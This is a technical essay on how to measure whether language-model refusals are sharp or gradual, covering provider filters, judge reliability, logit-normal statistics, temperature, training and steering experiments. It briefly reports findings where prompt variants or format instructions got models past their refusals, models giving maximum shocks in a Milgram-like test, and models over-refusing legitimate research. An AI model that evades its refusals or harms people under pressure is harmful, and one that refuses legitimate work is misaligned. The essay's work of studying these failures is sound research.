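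In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model solved nearly everything on the 14 attempts that got through, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00. Someone who saw only the outcomes might conclude that the model almost always refuses such puzzles.

Filters can also create a mixture of compliance and refusal. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Moonshot's filter for its Kimi K3 model blocked the same request ten times in a row after letting it through twice. The filter may have let the request through by chance, or it may have changed before the ten blocks. Either way, a compliance rate of 2 in 12 would describe the filter and not Kimi K3.

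Some providers pass a flagged request to another model instead of blocking it. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents, Claude Fable 5 alone handled 72.4% of trials, Claude Opus 4.8 alone handled 12.9%, and the rest used both. If the two models have different refusal boundaries, a researcher who thinks they are testing one model could find two clear groups of outcomes caused by the routing.

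Provider filters can affect results even when the model is open. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), the company hosting gpt-oss-120b apparently rejected 123 harmful prompts before the model received them. Larsen ran the four open models without a commercial service, so provider filters are an unlikely source of the variation in those results.

### What to record

Researchers can separate these causes if they record more than a final label. For each request, *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, records the prompt's identifier, the system tested, the response status, a flag for provider blocks, any returned text and the automatic label. Its main analysis treats a block as a safe outcome, since the user gets nothing, and a second analysis excludes blocks. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) also counts blocks as refusals but flags them separately.

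An evaluator should also save the settings, the time of the request, and the name of the model that responded. The evaluator should record each judge's label separately and keep "partial" as its own category. Having each judge label a sample of the texts twice shows how consistent that judge is. Judges can also refuse or return unusable output, and *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends recording those cases separately from real verdicts. If refusals counted as ordinary labels, a judge that refused everything would appear perfectly consistent.

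With such a record, an evaluator can distinguish cases that have the same compliance rate. In each of these invented examples, a prompt has twenty responses and an observed compliance rate of 50%.

| What the record contains | Source of the 50% |
|---|---|
| Ten written refusals and ten full answers, with both judges agreeing throughout | The model |
| Twenty similar half-answers, with labels that change when a judge rereads the same text | An inconsistent judge |
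| Twenty similar half-answers, which one judge always calls refusals and the other always calls compliance | Different rules for partial answers |
| Ten filter blocks and ten full answers | The filter |
| Ten refusals from one model and ten full answers from its substitute | The routing |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that studies report the judge's error rates, say whether they have corrected for them, and justify any use of one correction for several models. In Larsen's check on identical texts, the same judge gave inconsistent labels for 0.2% of the Llama prompts and 5.8% of the Qwen ones, so a correction based on Llama's responses would leave most of the noise in Qwen's.

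If evaluators keep the full text of each response, they can relabel it later with a better judge or a different rule for partial answers. They usually can't tell afterwards whether a filter or the model refused, so they need to save the provider's status codes when they collect the responses.

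## What a scarcity of mid-range rates would show

Gondil's conclusion that behaviour is rarely ambiguous suggests a simple argument. A gradual boundary would produce many prompts with mid-range compliance rates, but there are few, so the model must have two fixed regimes, complying and refusing, and switch between them.

The first premise is roughly right for the models that researchers have sampled most heavily, since only about 5% of Larsen's prompts had observed rates well away from both ends. The second premise is weaker, because a gradual boundary produces many mid-range rates only if many of the test prompts lie close to it, relative to the distance over which the compliance rate falls from 80% to 20%. If few prompts lie that close, mid-range rates will be scarce even when the boundary is gradual.

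### One population with two peaks

Suppose a set of requests forms a single population with no gap anywhere in it. The log-odds of compliance, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s. A rate of 80% corresponds to L = ln 4, or about 1.386, and a rate of 20% to −1.386. The share of prompts with mid-range rates is therefore

P(−1.386 < L < 1.386) = 2Φ(1.386/s) − 1,

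where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| s | Rates between 20% and 80% | Rates below 1% or above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | almost none |
| 3 | 36% | 13% |
| 5 | 22% | 36% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% |

When s is 10, a histogram of the rates has two tall peaks with very little between them. This looks like two regimes, even though the most common log-odds is zero, which is the boundary.

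The heaps appear because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, while rates must stay between 0% and 100%. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 moves the rate from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 5 to 6 only moves the rate from 99.3% to 99.8%. A wide range of log-odds gets squeezed into the last percentage point at each end. Statisticians call the resulting spread of rates logit-normal, and Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, give its density as

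f(p) = exp(−L²/2s²) / (s√(2π) p(1 − p)).

A peak or trough occurs where the slope of ln f(p) is zero, which requires L = s²(2p − 1). Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(L/2), the condition becomes

L = s² tanh(L/2).

L = 0 always satisfies this. Near zero, the right-hand side rises with slope s²/2, then flattens out, so the two sides can be equal elsewhere only if that slope is above 1. The spread of rates therefore has a single peak at 50% when s² is at most 2, and two peaks with a trough at 50% when s² is larger. Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the same threshold in *Unit-log-symmetric models*. When s is 1.5, just above the threshold, the peaks lie at 22% and 78% and are only 2% higher than the trough. When s is 3, they lie at about 0.01% and 99.99%.

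Vila and colleagues also examine log-odds that follow a Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. The rates then always pile up near 0% and 100%, and sometimes form a third peak at 50%. So even a small peak in the middle doesn't establish that the undecided prompts are a separate group.

Larsen's pooled totals fit this kind of population fairly well. A U-shaped beta curve roughly matches them, but so does a normal distribution of log-odds centred on about −11, with s just under 7. The centre is far below zero because the models refused most of the prompts. This distribution predicts that a little under 4% of prompt-model pairs would have between 5 and 15 compliances, close to the actual 4.8%, so there is no shortage of intermediate prompts for a second regime to explain.

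Jordan's results imply a broader spread. About 10% of the refused prompts drew mixed responses in four new tries, which is the share a normal distribution centred on zero would give if s were about 14. Under Jordan's most permissive rule for disputed labels, the mixed share was 22% to 35%, which requires an s of only 4 to 6.5. The apparent width of the population therefore depends heavily on the grading.

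The counterexample does become less plausible as s grows. For a population centred on zero, the mid-range share falls to 5% only when s reaches about 22. A prompt one standard deviation from the centre would then produce its rarer outcome once in 3.6 billion responses. If a balanced set of requests had so few mid-range rates at an ordinary temperature, two regimes would be a more natural explanation than one very wide spread.

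### How temperature empties the middle

Suppose a model chooses between two opening tokens, one of which always leads to compliance and the other to refusal. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature T, which also divides the log-odds of compliance by T. A compliance rate of 70% at temperature 1 corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. At temperature 0.5, the log-odds double to 1.69 and the rate rises to 84%. At temperature 0.3 the rate is 94%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

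Across a population of prompts, lowering the temperature from 1 to T changes s to s/T. If s is 1 at temperature 1, the rates form a single hump and 83% of them are mid-range. With the same model and prompts, the rates form two peaks at temperature 0.5, with 51% in the mid-range, and at 0.1 only 11% are mid-range. At temperature 0, the only mid-range rates come from near-ties that rounding can tip either way, so a scarcity of mid-range rates under greedy decoding is not evidence about the shape of the boundary.

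The calculation is exact only for two tokens. With more, temperature can change which outcome is more likely. Suppose refusals to a prompt always open with one token, which has a probability of 40%, while compliant responses open with any of three tokens at 20% each. The compliance rate is 60% at temperature 1 and 43% at 0.5. Under greedy decoding it is zero, because the most likely token opens a refusal.

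Some models may be close to this case. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) sampled open-ended answers to 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. In Llama 3.1 8B, 99.5% of refusals began with "I", while the most common openings of other responses were "The" (31%) and "To" (28%). These figures pool all the questions, and the openings for any one question are probably less varied.

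A full response also involves hundreds of later token choices, which the two-token calculation leaves out. For a set of prompts that a model mostly refuses, the calculation predicts slightly more compliance at temperature 1 than at lower settings, because more prompts lie just below 50% than just above it. Larsen instead found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, and suggests that the responses had become less coherent.

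### Benchmarks built from clear cases

The choice of prompts can make any model's refusal rates cluster near 0% and 100%. Most safety benchmarks contain either requests that a model should clearly refuse or ones it should clearly answer. Jordan's first pass, which took one response per prompt from six production models, shows how far apart these two kinds of benchmark are.

| Test suite | Type of prompt | Refusals written by the model |
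|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless but looks unsafe | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OKTest | Harmless but looks unsafe | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| PHTest, controversial part | Disputed | 3.0% to 20.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless, chosen to be difficult | 6.2% to 32.8% |
| FalseReject | Harmless, chosen to be difficult | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 59.7% to 98.4% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 80.8% to 97.8% |

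Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% of XSTest prompts and 97.8% of StrongREJECT prompts. Setting aside sampling error, at most 8% of XSTest prompts and 11% of StrongREJECT prompts could have mid-range refusal rates, since a larger share would pull the averages further from 0% and 100%. A researcher who pooled the two suites would find few prompts with mid-range rates, even if Haiku's refusal boundary were very gradual.

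The wording of benchmark prompts may also matter. Larsen found that prompts with openly harmful words such as "bomb" or "kill" were somewhat more stable (correlation 0.18) and that prompts of several sentences were less stable (−0.21). Both correlations are weak, but a collection of short, blunt requests will contain fewer undecided cases than a collection of the longer, vaguer requests that people often write.

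Careful review by experts can have a similar effect. Marshall and colleagues included a biology prompt only if their reviewers agreed on it, which removes requests that experts can't agree about. But they deliberately included harmless prompts close to the risk boundary, in 10 of the 24 themes that models should answer. Most of the 52 models still answered over 98% of the harmless set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, and its mistaken refusals clustered in the themes near the boundary. The same prompts can therefore be borderline for one model and easy for another, and a benchmark writer can't make them borderline for every model.

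Researchers sometimes deliberately exclude prompts with mid-range refusal rates. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed unambiguous examples to find the internal signals of refusal, so they collected 25 responses to each prompt and kept only prompts on which at least 80% were clear refusals or at least 80% were clear compliances. Anyone who reused the filtered prompts to study the spread of refusal rates would find no mid-range rates because the filter had removed them.

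Selection can't fully explain the scarcity, though. Most of the prompts that Jordan repeated came from FalseReject and OR-Bench-Hard, where several models have average refusal rates far from both 0% and 100%. The main count still found few prompts that drew a mix of compliance and refusal. Either the log-odds of refusal vary very widely across those prompts, or something in the models keeps refusal rates out of the middle range.

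### Training that pushes answers towards certainty

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, equal to a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard result that, under this penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

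If every compliant response to a prompt earns reward R₁ and every refusal earns R₀, this changes the log-odds of compliance by

(R₁ − R₀)/β.

If a prompt's compliance rate starts at 50% and complying earns a reward 1 higher than refusing, the rate becomes 73% with β at 1 and 99.995% with β at 0.1.

Now suppose the gaps for a set of such prompts are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the grader's preferences shift gradually from refusing to complying. A prompt has a mid-range rate only if its gap is within 1.386β of zero, which is true of 14% of prompts when β is 0.1 and under 3% when it is 0.02. Mid-range rates are scarce here even though the grader's preferences don't fall into two groups, because a weak penalty turns small preferences into near-certain behaviour.

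Two other theoretical papers support this account of the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome, which the KL penalty merely opposes, to the goal of maximising average reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on noisy pass-or-fail rewards. In its model, the probability of a bad answer goes to 0 or 1 unless the penalty is added, in which case it can settle where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting log-odds.

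Training might make mid-range refusal rates scarce even where the grader scores refusals and answers equally. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that can't represent the ideal policy exactly and predicts that a small β will push them towards an ever narrower set of acceptable outputs. If a grader accepted both a polite refusal and a careful answer, the formula above would leave the log-odds unchanged, but actual training could still settle on one of the two. This extends the paper's qualitative prediction to a case it doesn't specifically address.

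The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) sharpens refusals. Post-training can leave fewer prompts with mid-range refusal rates by shifting a whole set of prompts away from the boundary or by spreading their log-odds of refusal further apart. Only spreading them makes the decision sharper, and an average refusal rate isn't enough to tell which happened.

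*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) measured refusals when a picture did not contain enough information to answer a question. In one test condition, supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, and a preference method called ORPO raised refusal rates to between 83.9% and 94.9%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, produced rates of 31.1% and 40.4% in two models and 88.7% in a third. Up to a third of replies mixed refusing with answering. Training changed the average refusal rates but did not reliably produce a clear choice between refusing and answering. These refusals were for lack of evidence, and refusals for safety may behave differently.

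For harmful requests, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO made safe tokens less probable than they were in the original model. We would expect the opposite if safety training always made refusals more certain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changed the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, and that the original direction had only limited influence on the trained models. This complicates the idea of stretching, because post-training seems to alter which features of a request count towards refusal as well as how strongly they count.

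Some of the certainty may have nothing to do with refusal. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write lists of digits that followed a stated distribution. In one task, no digit was supposed to have a probability above 20%. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two DeepSeek models put, on average, around 90% or more on a single digit at each step. Mistral Small, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o spread their probabilities more widely, though still less than the task required. Larsen's study included the same Llama and Qwen models. If a model is this certain when choosing digits, its certainty about borderline requests need not come from a mechanism specific to refusals.

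OpenAI already has a good pair of models for testing the effect of safety training. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, it trained two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining data and post-training recipe. It taught one to either refuse or comply, and the other to be as helpful as safety allows. Sampling both repeatedly on the same borderline prompts would show whether training a model to choose between refusing and complying makes mid-range refusal rates scarce. The paper also compares o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but that pair is less suitable because the models differ in many other respects.

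### A gap in the log-odds

A model might also follow a two-regime policy, first sorting requests into permitted and forbidden classes and then responding accordingly, much as a provider's filter with a fixed cutoff does. This is a stronger claim than that the boundary is steep. Two regimes should produce two clusters in the log-odds of refusal, with a gap around zero, whereas a steep boundary alone could leave one broad spread that peaks at zero.

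Both cases can produce the same share of mid-range rates. In the table, the first population's log-odds follow one normal distribution centred on zero, with s = 20. The second population has two equal clusters, centred on log-odds of −6 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 3. The three bands are equally wide in log-odds.

| Population | Rates of 20% to 80% | 80% to 98.5% | 98.5% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
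| One broad spread | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Two clusters | 5.5% | 10.7% | 17.6% |

The difference lies in prompts that most studies would treat as settled. The number of prompts per band stays about the same in the single spread but rises quickly with distance from the boundary in the clustered population. A researcher can't detect this with twenty responses, because it requires distinguishing a rate of 98% from one of 99.9%. Rates further out are even harder to distinguish, since a model complies about once in 150 responses at a log-odds of −5 and once in 22,000 at −10.

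*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives some reason to expect a continuous tail. It found that many queries have a small but non-zero probability, often below 1%, of producing a particular behaviour, so prompts that look settled in a small sample may have quite different true rates. But a cluster centred on a rate of 0.2% would also contain many prompts with small non-zero rates, so the finding alone doesn't rule out two regimes.

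The number of prompts matters too. In a benchmark of 200 prompts, the clustered population would have about 11 in the first band and 21 in the second, and chance could easily obscure that difference. Researchers need many more prompts near the boundary, and they should choose them by features of the requests or by human ratings. If they choose prompts because the model's responses were split, the sample is guaranteed to contain mid-range refusal rates.

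When researchers deliberately add borderline prompts, the share of mid-range refusal rates mostly reflects how many they added. The useful result is whether the log-odds of refusal fill the range around zero or leave a gap there no matter how similar the requests are.

### Reading log-odds from token probabilities

When a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can estimate the log-odds of refusal without collecting thousands of responses. The simplest method is to take the probability that the response opens with a typical refusal token. Epifantsev and colleagues used "I" for Llama 3.1 8B and "I" or "As" for Qwen3 8B. These tokens opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 94.4% of Qwen's, but only 1.7% and 0.8% of their other responses.

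Refusals were rare in the Llama data, so despite those strong figures, about one in eight of the responses that began with "I" was not a refusal. The labels are also not fully independent of the measure, because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which begin with "I".

A harder test gave a weaker result. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would open with "I can't" with labels from a model and human reviewers. About 88% of refusals began with that phrase. The probability was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

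Errors in a first-token measure can also create false clusters. Suppose that, on every prompt, Llama opens 1.7% of its compliant responses and 99.5% of its refusals with "I". The measured log-odds of refusal then can't fall below −4.1 or rise above 5.3, so prompts with true log-odds of 8, 15 and 30 would all appear at about 5.3. A single broad population would therefore show up as two clusters near these limits, which could be mistaken for evidence of two regimes.

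Using more phrases helps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a set of refusal openings:

P(refuse) = Σ P(y | x), with P(y | x) = Π P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the prompt, y is one opening in the set, and yₜ is its tth token. The sum misses any refusal whose opening is not in the set. It can also count helpful responses as refusals, since the set includes "No," which can begin a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question.

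No set of openings can account for a response that changes course later. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers. How serious this problem is depends on the type of training. According to *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, DPO mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, while supervised fine-tuning on augmented data also substantially changes later ones. Another obstacle is that the commercial interfaces Gu and colleagues used returned only the five most likely tokens at each step, which hides the rare openings that matter most at extreme log-odds.

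Token probabilities are therefore most useful when researchers check them against sampled responses. Researchers could take 50 prompts with a wide range of estimated refusal rates, collect several hundred responses to each, and see where the token probabilities and the sampled rates diverge. If the token probabilities level off while the sampled rates keep changing, clusters of token probabilities beyond that point are not evidence of separate regimes.

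### When mid-range rates are common

Finding many mid-range compliance rates would not prove that the requests were ambiguous either. A model that barely distinguishes one request from another has a small s. If s is 1 and the population is centred on the boundary, 83% of the model's rates are mid-range, whatever the requests are about. A high temperature has a similar effect, because in the two-token case it brings all the log-odds closer to zero.

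Prompt details irrelevant to whether the model should help can also move a rate into or out of the middle. Epifantsev and colleagues found that, on questions Llama 3.1 8B usually refused, an instruction about the answer's format lowered the probability of the refusal token from about 0.5 to 0.05. The instruction didn't change what knowledge was requested, so any ambiguity about whether to answer was unchanged.

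A model may also put its boundary in the wrong place. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, three models refused more than half of the biology prompts written as legitimate research requests, and Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of them. These are averages, so they don't show how many individual prompts had mid-range refusal rates. But if a model's boundary runs through a set of clearly legitimate requests, it will help with some of them only part of the time, and that inconsistency is the model's error.

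To test whether mid-range refusal rates are linked to ambiguity, researchers need people to judge the same prompts without seeing the model's responses. They can then check whether the prompts people disagree about are also the ones with log-odds closest to zero.

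## What happens when a request is changed by degrees

Changing one feature of a request in small steps, and sampling the model repeatedly at each step, tests the shape of a refusal boundary more directly than a histogram of compliance rates over unrelated prompts. Researchers have come close to this test by rewriting requests, changing the preceding instructions, and adjusting a model's internal state. In the experiments below, they did not fit a separate curve to each prompt from repeated responses, so the results are better evidence of where boundaries lie and what moves them than of how steep they are.

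### Fitting a response curve

Suppose a café owner asks a model to write a customer review of the café, and 21 versions of the request call for anywhere from 0 to 20 invented details. A researcher sends each version 20 times in fresh conversations and fits a logistic curve to the compliance rates:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(x − m))).

Here x is the number of invented details. The midpoint, m, is the number of details at which the compliance rate crosses 50%. The slope, b, is how much the log-odds of compliance fall with each extra detail, so the mid-range zone is 2.77/b details wide.

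If m is 10 and b is 0.5, that zone is about five and a half steps wide, and the versions with 8 to 12 invented details have mid-range rates. When the steps cover the whole curve, the standard errors are roughly 1/√(nb) for the midpoint and b√(0.3b/n) for the slope, where n is the number of responses per step. With 20 responses per step, or 420 in total, the standard error is about 0.3 steps for the midpoint and about 9% of its value for the slope.

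A very steep curve is harder to measure. If the model complies 20 times out of 20 with ten invented details and refuses 20 times out of 20 with eleven, the fit keeps improving as b grows, so the data give only a lower limit on b. The 95% Wilson interval for the compliance rate extends down to 84% at ten details and up to 16% at eleven. The log-odds of complying therefore fall by at least 3.3 in that step, and the mid-range zone is at most 0.84 steps wide. Finer steps would narrow this down, but one invented detail is the smallest step possible.

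### What counts as a small step

In the café example, the same compliance curve can look sharp or gradual depending on how many details are added between tests. The compliance rate is 92% with five invented details and 8% with fifteen. A researcher who tested only those two versions would seem to see a switch, while one who added details one at a time would see a gradual decline.

Gondil reports "relatively sharp transitions", with refusals far more common for requests classed as likely harmful than for those classed as borderline. But the two classes contain different requests, and nobody measured how far apart they are, so the difference in refusals doesn't show how sharp the transition is.

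One solution is to have people rate each version for risk and report the width of the mid-range zone in rating points. Another, which works whatever the feature's units, is to compare the zone with the effect of harmless rewording. If such rewordings shifted the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.3, a prompt at 50% would stay between about 35% and 65% under nearly all of them. If the standard deviation were 5, a rewording would often move the prompt out of the mid-range zone, and the boundary would be sharp for most practical purposes.

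### The averaging error

Averaging over prompts can make abrupt switches look gradual. Suppose a model switches from always complying to always refusing at step 1 for the first of ten prompts, at step 2 for the second, and so on up to step 10. The average compliance rate is 90% at step 1, 80% at step 2 and 0% at step 10. A curve through these averages has a mid-range zone about six steps wide, even though the rate for each prompt is always 100% or 0%.

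The size of the error depends on how much the midpoints vary. If we treat a response curve as a cumulative distribution, a logistic curve with slope b has variance π²/(3b²). Averaging prompts that share this slope but have midpoints with variance v gives a curve with variance

π²/(3b²) + v.

When b is 5, each prompt's mid-range zone is about half a step wide. If the midpoints are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 steps, the averaged curve has a mid-range zone about five steps wide.

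The variance of the average curve can't be smaller than that of the individual curves. A steep average curve is therefore good evidence that individual prompts switch steeply, while a smooth one is little evidence either way. To measure that steepness, researchers need to fit a separate midpoint and slope for each prompt. A hierarchical model can then estimate the typical slope separately from the spread of midpoints.

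Even one response per step helps distinguish an abrupt switch from a gradual one if the researcher keeps each prompt's results in order. An abrupt switch produces an unbroken run of compliances and then one of refusals, while in a gradual switch the two tend to alternate near the midpoint.

### One large step across the boundary

Jordan tested what happens when a request for something usable, such as instructions, becomes a request for an explanation of the same topic. Of the 400 mixed cases from the screening, 324 clearly asked for something usable. Jordan obtained suitable rewrites for 265 of them and sent each rewrite to the model four times. Of these, 263 got an answer all four times, or 257 if disputed labels count as refusals.

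Regression to the mean can't explain this. Some of the original prompts would have received four answers if sampled again without rewriting, but Jordan estimated the expected number at about 29, or at most 82 by a more cautious calculation.

The change was also too large to show how steep the boundary is. The original prompts drew compliance about 25% of the time in a fresh test, and the rewrites about 99%. That is a rise of about 5.7 in log-odds, roughly twice the distance between 20% and 80%. A step that large crosses the whole mid-range zone whether the boundary is steep or gentle. Jordan's result places the boundary somewhere between asking for usable content and asking for an explanation, but measuring its slope would require a series of versions in between.

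Jordan also didn't run a paraphrase control, in which a model rewrites each prompt but still asks for the same thing, so some of the effect could come from the rewriting itself. A smaller test makes this less likely to be the main cause. Jordan changed only who would benefit from a request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the time when the purpose was to help others and 76.5% when it was self-serving. The two versions had identical refusal rates in 56 of 88 pairs, so rewriting a prompt doesn't always change how often this model refuses it.

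### Moving the boundary with instructions

Developers can also keep the request the same and change a model's refusals by editing the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. A stricter system prompt might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might make the model refuse more of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two effects.

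Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to 13 models. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Discriminability, d′, and the criterion, c, are

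d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. One that refuses 97% and 25% has the same d′ but a c of −0.60.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts with eight different priorities and three levels of detail. The prompts mainly moved the criterion, c, which averaged 0.55 when they prioritised answering and 0.30 when they prioritised refusing. All 13 models shifted in that direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but left d′ at about 2.4. The priorities affected d′ less consistently, with averages of 2.46 for prompts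 that prioritised answering and 2.25 for those that prioritised evidence.

The results for frontier models rest on few requests. Ten open models responded to 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the system prompts still affected c more than d′. But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of H. The labels are also uncertain. The main judge, Llama 3.1 8B, saw only the responses, and a human reader agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 frontier-model responses.

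Neither measure gives the slope of a response curve. A model that switches abruptly on every prompt would still have a low d′ if its boundary disagreed with the benchmark's labels. A high d′ could come from a steep boundary or from safe and unsafe requests that lie far apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth draw a smooth curve for each model, but they calculate it from d′ and note that it is not an empirical sweep of thresholds.

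Their approach suggests a useful experiment. A researcher could keep the requests fixed and gradually make the system prompt stricter, which would move the boundary past each request in turn.

It would help to compare a model's responses to the same request under different conditions. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that accept pictures as well as text. It counts the requests that a model refuses only with the picture and those that it refuses only without it, adds 0.5 to each count, and takes the natural logarithm of their ratio. Counts of 30 and 10 give 1.07, and equal counts give zero. Unlike d′ and c, this measure doesn't assume normal distributions. With only one response per request in each condition, though, random variation in the responses adds to both counts and pulls the result towards zero.

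### Variation around a prompt

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) measured how much refusals vary among close variants of the same prompt. Heverin tested 25 variants of each of 66 harmful prompts that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variants and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. But 31.8% of the original prompts for GPT-4.1 and 27.7% of those for GPT-4o had at least one variant that the model complied with partly or fully.

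For each model, all the exceptions came from fewer than half of the prompts. If every variant had had the same 5.3% chance of success with GPT-4.1, about 74% of the original prompts would have had at least one exception. Only 32% did, and those averaged about four exceptions in 25 variants.

The type of output requested mattered more than the type of change. Heverin found exceptions in 24.0% of GPT-4.1's responses and 16.0% of GPT-4o's for one type of harmful text, but found none in either model's responses to requests for malware code. The type of change was only weakly associated with the outcome (Cramér's V below 0.09, where 1 is a perfect association). This fits Jordan's finding that refusals depend heavily on the type of output requested.

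The variants have no natural order, so they can't be used to estimate a slope. Some also changed the scope or level of detail, so a model could reasonably treat them differently. And since each variant received only one response, the results don't separate the effect of wording from chance. With several responses to each variant, researchers could calculate how far rewording moves the log-odds of refusal, which would provide the scale that response curves need.

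Gondil's three wordings per request have the same limitation. The outcome differed between wordings for 75 of 300 requests on GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 on the two Claude models, and 18 on Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5.2's rate, a quarter of requests, is high given Gondil's conclusion that behaviour is rarely ambiguous.

### A graded series within one conversation

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, adapted Stanley Milgram's study, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. A language model took the volunteer's place and had 12 buttons of increasing strength. If the model refused, a scripted experimenter insisted, up to five times per trial. A further refusal ended the trial.

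The study tested 11 open models in eight conditions, with 30 trials per model in each. The table gives results for five models in the simplest condition, which had no shutdown threat or forced button presses and kept the model's own comments in the conversation. The averages for the first refusal include only trials in which the model refused.

| Model | Average last button pressed | Average first refusal | Earliest first refusal | Largest gap between first and final refusal |
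|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 | 9.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 10.4 | 9.7 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1 | 12 |

Kimi K2.5 seems to switch sharply from complying to refusing within a trial, but the point where it switches varies between trials. Once it refused, it went at most one button further, even when the experimenter insisted. It first refused at button 1 in one trial but pressed button 8 in another. In at least one trial, gpt-oss-20B refused at the first button but still ended up giving the strongest shock.

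A model has a new chance to refuse at each button, so the chance that it has refused at least once would grow even if severity made no difference. A model with a 10% chance of refusing at each button would refuse by button 7 in more than half of its trials, although its compliance rate would be 90% at every button. The point of first refusal is therefore not the midpoint of a response curve.

Earlier responses in a conversation can also affect later ones. Jordan found that refusing one request lowered compliance with an unrelated request by 12 to 31 percentage points in five of nine models and raised it in two. Kimi may therefore have kept refusing after its first refusal because of the conversation history rather than a steep boundary.

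The conversation history clearly mattered in the obedience experiment. When Pihlakas and Dagohoy removed DeepSeek-V3's earlier comments but kept its record of presses and refusals, the last button it pressed rose from 7.4 to 11.4 on average. To measure a response curve, researchers would need to present each level of severity in a fresh conversation with the same history.

### Turning up an internal refusal signal

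Text can change only in whole words, but researchers can adjust a model's internal activity by any amount. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) obtained a refusal direction by averaging the internal activity produced by prompts that called for refusal and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. They then added this direction at different strengths while the model was responding, keeping the prompt the same so that only the strength changed.

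Researchers tested three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones. With a direction based on safety refusals, Gemma 2 9B refused 25% of the harmless prompts at strength 10, 59% at 30 and 99% at 60. With a direction based on incomplete requests, it refused 20%, 38% and 47% at the same strengths. The same strength therefore has different effects in different directions, even within one model.

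As the strength of the safety signal increased from 0 to 1, Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 26% to 31%. At 2.5, the next strength measured, the model refused all of them. Without measurements between 1 and 2.5, the results don't show whether refusals rose gradually or suddenly.

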